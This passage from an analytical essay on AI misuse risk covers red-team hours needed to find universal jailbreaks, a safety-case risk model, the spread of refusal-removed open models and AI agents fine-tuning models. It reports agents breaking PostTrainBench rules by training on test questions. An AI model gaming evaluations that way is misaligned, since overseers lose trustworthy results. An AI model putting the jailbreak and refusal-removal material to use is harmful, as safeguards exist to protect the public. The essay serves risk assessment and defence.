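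A specialist on McQueen's team judged that a novice could exploit 3 of 20 known vulnerabilities, a beginner 6, an intermediate attacker 11 and an expert all 20. If none of the known vulnerabilities works, the attacker has to wait for a new one they can exploit. McQueen and colleagues assume that a new vulnerability appears about once a month, which gives an average wait of about 21 days for the expert and 193 for the novice.

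The expert is therefore about nine times as fast when both have to wait for something new, and has no advantage when a finished tool is available. The exact numbers don't deserve much trust, since they depend on one specialist's opinion of 20 cases, and McQueen and colleagues say that they have not validated some of their assumptions. But their approach suggests that describing a more skilled attacker as "three times as fast" is too simple, because a figure that is roughly right for one kind of work may be badly wrong for another.

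They also applied the model to a real control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade removed 86% of the known vulnerabilities, but only 42% of those in the component that gave attackers the easiest route. The time needed to break into that component rose by just 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. So the number of weaknesses a developer has fixed is a poor guide to how much harder an attack has become.

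### Measured hours on AI safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert red-teamer needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading AI systems released six months apart. The search took 10 minutes on one system and over 7 hours on the other, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, which Jonsson and Olovsson would call a standard attack, and the 7 hours developing a new attack on the stronger system. That system's developer had apparently blocked the known methods, but the result doesn't show how long a second new attack would take.

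Each time also comes from a single success. Under the constant-rate model, a success after 7 hours is consistent with an average time of about 2 to 280 hours (a 95% confidence interval). If the two systems were equally hard to defeat, a 40-fold gap in this direction would turn up about once in 41 comparisons. The difference is probably real, especially since public methods worked on only one of the systems, but under this model the true ratio could easily be 10 or 200.

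AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the 7-hour one, but it doesn't give a number. McQueen and colleagues' model suggests why one number might not be enough. A novice could perhaps find and use a public weakness in an afternoon, but might never develop a new attack.

The 7 hours also comes from biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so it isn't a good guide to AI safeguards in general. AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful request from the same system. Simple, widely available methods worked on some recent systems, and safeguards on open-weight models also failed quickly. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort each developer puts into its defences.

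AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, so the zero-success bound doesn't apply to those tests, and the useful measure is how long each success took. At the invented expert wage of $150 an hour used earlier, the labor for the two attacks would have cost $25 and a little over $1,000. These amounts don't include the years the expert spent acquiring the skills.

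### From red-team hours to estimated risk

A developer may want to know whether seven hours, or seven hundred, is enough to keep the risk acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could argue that the risk is acceptably low for a model it offers as a paid service. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use.

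The attacker in the example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need to make. Red teamers then try to get useful answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many requests each of them has fulfilled after each hour. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned but lets them keep their accounts, because bans would slow the search for weaknesses. It then adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, which another team has measured. Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours that anyone worked.

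This gives the time $E(r)$ needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per hour when there are no safeguards, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ hours without safeguards and $r/Q+E(r)$ hours with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same requests in either case and ends up with the same chance of causing harm, only later:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

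Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ give the chance of success after a certain number of hours, without and with safeguards. Safeguards reduce risk in this model because some people give up before they have spent the extra time. If there are $a$ attempts a year, each success does an average amount of damage $D$, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to work, the expected yearly damage is

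$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this once for a world with the protected model and once for a world without it. The difference is the risk the model adds.

An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and that a novice who uses the model without safeguards has a 20% chance of success after 480 hours and 600 requests, and no chance before then. (A real curve would rise gradually.)

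| Situation | Hours needed | Attackers willing to work that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1,500 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Model without safeguards | 480 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Evading the safeguards takes 30 minutes per request | 780 | 10% | 0.20 |
| One universal jailbreak, found in 40 hours, works for every request | 520 | 25% | 0.50 |

The safeguards in the third row reduce the added risk from 0.56 successes a year to 0.16. Those in the last row reduce it only to 0.46, even though the jailbreak takes 40 hours of work. The added risk depends as much on how the evasion time is spread over the requests as on how long it takes to get the first answer, so a red team that stops at its first success has measured only part of what is needed to estimate it.

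Applying the red team's times to a novice is probably one of the safer steps in the argument. The testers have experience evading safeguards, the developer pays them well for success, and they get at least as much information and equipment as a novice would. Real novices should usually be slower, so the estimate is conservative. A novice could use some of the $30,000 to hire an expert, but Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by giving the red team enough money to buy jailbreaks on the black market.

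Their assumption that novices make the same requests in either case is more doubtful. Someone who needs 30 minutes to get each answer might ask only the 100 most important questions and look up the rest in textbooks, which would reduce the time spent on evasion from 300 hours to 50. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative.

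Extending the curves beyond the measured hours has all the problems of the constant-rate model. Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teaming continue for as long as the model is in use, so that the developer never has to extrapolate very far. They also simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices need time to make use of the jailbreak, so a developer who can respond within one month would be fast enough. But they assume that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers, and they warn that a month would be far too slow if someone with a jailbreak could do large-scale harm in a few days.

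The weakest step is the conversion of hours into risk. The number of attempts, the damage from each success and how long attackers are willing to work all come from a survey of experts. The estimate of how long attackers will work matters a great deal. If 20% of attackers in the example would work for 780 hours, instead of 10%, the added risk in the third row rises from 0.16 to 0.36. A red team can't check that percentage, and researchers can't get it by surveying people who plan mass-casualty attacks.

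Experts may also misjudge the chance of success. In the biology trial described earlier, they overestimated the novices and wrongly expected AI to raise the completion rate. Those errors overstated the danger, which is the safer mistake, but the next survey could understate it.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters", but argue that it is generally better than no model. That seems right if the developer publishes the evasion times separately from the final estimate, so that readers who disagree with the experts about how patient attackers are can use their own numbers.

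## What happens to the budget when expertise is shared or supplied by AI?

An attacker may need fewer skilled hours than the calculations so far suggest, because they mostly assume that he does the skilled work himself or pays someone to do it. Once one person has modified a model and published the result, others can use it without repeating her work, and AI agents can now do some tasks that used to require an ML engineer. A modification budget can therefore go out of date even if the model never changes.

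### First attacks and repeat attacks

Smartcard certification accounts for shared expertise by separating the effort of making an attack work the first time from the effort of repeating it once it is known. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) assumes that the first attacker writes a script with step-by-step instructions and that somebody else follows it to attack another card. The second attacker therefore often needs less time and skill.

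Suppose an expert takes ten weeks to break a card for the first time. On the smartcard scale, this first attack scores 5 points for time and 5 for expertise. If her script lets a layman repeat the attack in under an hour, the repetition adds no points and the total for these two factors is 10. If repeating the attack took an expert another ten weeks, it would add 8 points for time and 4 for expertise, and the total would be 22.

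Time spent repeating an attack earns more points than the same time spent on the first attack. This suits a company that has issued a million cards, because an attack that takes weeks per card can't do much damage, however easy it was to invent. Certification bodies can also declare a type of attack mature, after which inventing it earns no points for time or expertise. The same attack then scores lower on the next card, even though that card is no weaker.

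The guide treats full sharing as a worst case because rival criminal groups that attack cards for profit may not share their scripts. For AI models, the attacker's budget depends heavily on whether the people who modify the models publish the results.

### 400 hours once, then one hour each

Suppose an expert spends 400 hours modifying a published model and puts the new version online, where anyone can download it and get it running in an hour. At the invented wages used earlier, $150 an hour for experts and $20 for laymen, the development cost is $60,000 and the repeat cost is $20. For $n$ users, the average cost per user is

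$$\frac{60{,}000+20n}{n}.$$

| Users | Total hours | Hours per user | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 401 | $60,020 |
| 100 | 500 | 5 | $620 |
| 10,000 | 10,400 | 1.04 | $26 |

The expert pays $60,000 and each user pays $20, however many users there are, so nobody pays the average. An evaluator estimating what a particular attacker can do should therefore use the $20 figure once the modified version is public. Before then, the $60,000 matters because it limits how many people could make such a version, which affects how soon one appears.

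The one hour only covers getting the model running. Turning its answers into laboratory work still takes time and domain expertise, which downloading the model doesn't provide.

A jailbreak for a model on a company's own servers can also take little effort to reuse, but only until the company blocks it, which isn't possible with a modified model that people already have on their own computers.

### How many modified models are there?

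*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original models with refusals removed that were published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts made the originals and at least 1,011 made the copies, and only 24% of the accounts that made originals also redistributed models. So most of the people who spread these models aren't the people who know how to make them. The copies also stay available when an original is removed.

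Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models made with one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. The counts differ because they cover different things, and none is exact. 10a Labs searched by keyword, used a language model to classify the results, and counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. The originals and copies it found equal about 0.4% of the 2.67 million public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) found at the end of February 2026. But an attacker needs only one such model, and they are often identifiable by name.

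*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 downloadable modified models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

Making these models has also become easier. Before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing refusals took a working knowledge of how language models are built. Then someone released a free tool that automated the job, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The tool made roughly half of the new ones. Other methods still produced about 150 a month, well above the old average, so the tool can't explain the whole increase. Part of it may reflect the growing number of open models.

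10a Labs also counted new applications built on such models. The count rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, before the tool existed, when downloading and running the models was getting easier. The timing suggests that making the models easier to run repeatedly did more to spread their use than making them easier to develop, although a coincidence in timing is weak evidence.

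All these counts are about refusal removal, so they don't show that people publish models with added skill in virology or network intrusion. Training a model to add such skills takes more expertise than removing refusals, and a group that did it for an attack would have good reasons to keep the model private.

### Whose budget should include the work?

A company could publish a more dangerous model without meaning any harm. In METR's example, a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights. OpenAI's threat model left this case out, and nobody asked METR to judge whether gpt-oss would pose risks if someone with more resources than the assumed adversary improved it, accidentally or on purpose.

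Such a start-up could be better placed than any attacker in the earlier sections. It can advertise for virologists, pay them with investors' money and keep going for years. Ten employees working 2,000 hours each would work a total of 20,000 person-hours in one year. A novice who then downloads the model benefits from all of that work while spending one hour of his own time.

The start-up's 20,000 hours belong in its own budget, and the novice's budget should include only what he spends himself. For him, the start-up's model is part of the starting point. Let $P_t$ be the set of versions of the model that anyone can get on date $t$, including the original. The capability is within reach of a user $U$, helped by a modifier $A$ with budget $B$, if

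$$\max_{M'\in P_t}\;\max_{m:\;c_A(m)\le B} S_C\big(m(M'),\,U\big)\;\ge\; s.$$

If nobody helps the user, $A$ and $U$ are the same person. Because copies are hard to remove, $P_t$ mostly grows, which raises the best score achievable with a fixed budget.

On the day of release, $P_t$ contains only the original model, so the developer has to guess what others will add. To do this, the developer needs a second budget, set to match the best-resourced group likely to publish an improved version. The developer can modify the model within that larger budget and then test what a novice can do with the result. A secret state programme might have more resources than any start-up, but it is unlikely to publish its model, so its hours belong only in the state's own profile. If someone sells a modified model instead of giving it away, the buyer's budget should include the price, which may be a small fraction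 of the development cost.

### AI agents as ML engineers

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents fine-tune models. Each agent gets a small "base" model, which has been through only the first long stage of training. The agent has ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score on one test as much as it can, with internet access but no starting code or training data. There are four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, coding, use of software functions, creative writing and health advice. Agents may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. A language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

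The base models averaged 7.5% across the tests, and the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers had trained for general use scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the base models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. On the narrow task of using software functions, however, an agent brought a Google model to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which had to be good at many other things.

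In one run, an agent raised a model's score on a coding test from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes. The run cost $4.62 in model fees and at most about $30 in GPU time. Together, these would pay a proficient engineer for at most about 35 minutes at the illustrative rate of $60 an hour.

Those results are from March 2026, and agents have improved since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39.0% for the system it introduces. Longer runs help too. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on one base model for 104 hours, and their best single score was 66.9, level with the 66.4 of the developer's own version. On tasks that the agents had not seen, the model they submitted was still statistically indistinguishable from the developer's. (*Athanor* used a different set of tests, so its scores can't be compared with the others.)

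An attacker without ML expertise can now buy at least a basic fine-tuning job, which the novice in the first section's example could not do. But this evidence doesn't show that an agent could make a model dangerous. The models in PostTrainBench have at most 4 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as the gpt-oss model that OpenAI modified, and its tests have answers or grading rules that software can apply. An agent on a commercial service may also decline to prepare training data about pathogens.

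### What AI companies report about their own work

Two AI companies have published stronger claims about their own systems. Both are self-reported, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which Claude must speed up code that trains a small model, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

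The speed-up of 52 can't be converted into human hours, because Anthropic doesn't say how long a person would take to reach it. It might take days or be beyond most people. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the code was at the start, and that it doesn't carry over to real training runs. The test shows that an agent went from achieving slightly less than a person does in a working day to achieving far more, in eleven months and on a task where software can measure success.

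In a second experiment, two Anthropic researchers and a group of Claude agents worked on the same open problem, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, the researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. If the researchers worked full-time, they used about 80 person-hours, a tenth of the agents' hours. Agent hours and person-hours are different units, so a log should not add them together. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

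OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company bases this claim on its own measurements. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If a red team there worked at the same ratio, a reported budget of 300 person-hours would leave out about 930 agent-hours.

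The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent work a day at public prices. At that rate, the 20 working days of "a competent ML engineer with four weeks" would cost more than $12,000, which is more than the whole budget of RAND's OC2 attacker.

### Where agents still need people

More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's own figures. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

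Independent evidence supports this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and GPUs for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing.

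The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half their money unspent. Another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

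Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The task was also harder than most attacks in one respect, because it required originality and an attacker doesn't need to find anything original. An attacker who has a test that measures what he wants faces a task more like PostTrainBench.

Even there, agents make poor decisions about what to try. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found that agents changed their general approach from one training run to the next only 2.1% of the time, and otherwise adjusted details. When a second agent offered advice, the first adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy.

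In another experiment, by Lim and colleagues, a person interrupted an agent's run once and told it to switch to a different, named approach. The agent's final score on a mathematics test was 17.4 points higher than when it worked alone. A general request to reconsider had no effect. The researchers chose the moment and the new approach themselves, so the result shows what good advice can achieve, and most people's advice would be worse. This still matters for a budget in hours, because such a budget counts the minute spent typing the instruction but not the years of experience needed to get it right. As agents take over the routine work, the hours needed can fall to almost nothing while the expertise needed stays the same.

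Good advice can also be shared. *TrainExplorer* gives its agents a library of more than 300 research papers on training methods and has them change one part of the process at a time. With the same underlying model, its agents changed strategy from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a standard scaffold, and the average score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%. Anyone who obtains the library and software can skip the work of building them and only has to do the work of using them.

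### Putting a date on the budget

The invented effort log from earlier illustrates how agents could change a budget. In it, an ML engineer worked 120 hours and a security specialist worked 40. Suppose agents take over the learning, the scaffold and the training runs, which took 83 of those 160 hours, and the engineer spends one hour supervising for every ten hours the agents replace. The two people still collect the data and check the answers themselves.

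| | Hours without agents | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| ML engineer | 120 | 48 |
| Security specialist | 40 | 37 |
| **Total** | **160** | **85** |

A four-week budget now covers nearly two such projects. The mix of skills also changes, because the engineer's hours fall by 60% and the specialist's by only 8%. Better agents can't reduce the total much further unless they also take over the data work and the checking, which account for 77 hours.

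A budget in human hours therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools and AI systems the attacker may use. The list should include the scaffold, since the same OpenAI model scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in a general-purpose one. The budget should also state how much the attacker may spend on agents, because an agent turns compute into something close to labor. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor may be too low if they were made before such agents existed.

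A complete version of the familiar phrase might read "In October 2026, one competent ML engineer with 160 person-hours over four weeks, $3,000 for commercial AI agents in their standard scaffolds, and any modified model public on that date." Test scores need dates and versions too. *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses a later version of PostTrainBench that omits the function-calling test, on which agents had gained the most, so its averages can't be compared with the older ones.

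The agents should be ones the attacker could get. The Joint Interpretation Library's smartcard guide tells laboratories to distinguish procedures that only they have from those available outside, and to rate an attack as if outsiders had carried it out. A developer whose red team uses an unreleased agent should rate its attacks the same way, or at least disclose that the agent is unreleased.

If a red team succeeded with a published model in 160 hours, later attackers who know the method will need no more than that, because the weights haven't changed. But a failure after 160 hours becomes weaker evidence every year of what an attacker with newer agents could do in the same time. The developer can't withdraw a published model, so a failed attack on one is worth repeating when much better agents appear.

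### Which skills stay scarce?

Someone could object that agents replace only the labor that was never the real obstacle. On this view, writing training code was always fairly easy to learn or hire someone to do. Most attackers are limited more by not knowing what to aim for, failing to recognise a bad result, or lacking skill in the field of harm. A budget that includes those skills would then stay roughly valid even if agents did all the programming.

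Anthropic partly agrees. It says that its staff's remaining advantage is in judgment, such as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, but reports that this advantage is shrinking. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

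An attacker needs less of this judgment than a research company does. He already knows what he wants, and when removing refusals he can see whether the model answers. The objection is therefore weak for refusal removal, and not much stronger for the parts of hacking where an agent can use software to check whether an attempt worked.

The case for counting domain expertise is much stronger for biology. No program can confirm that a new laboratory protocol works, and agents sometimes get good scores by cheating. In PostTrainBench, the best agent broke the rules in 12 of its 84 runs, mostly by training on test questions or close copies of them. An attacker who knows no biology could easily accept a model that had only memorised the test. Even with a sound model, he would still have to do the practical work, and in the biology trial described earlier, help from mid-2025 AI did not make novices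 more likely to complete it. Domain expertise therefore still matters in the budget for this kind of attack, though the hours of ML labor may soon matter very little.
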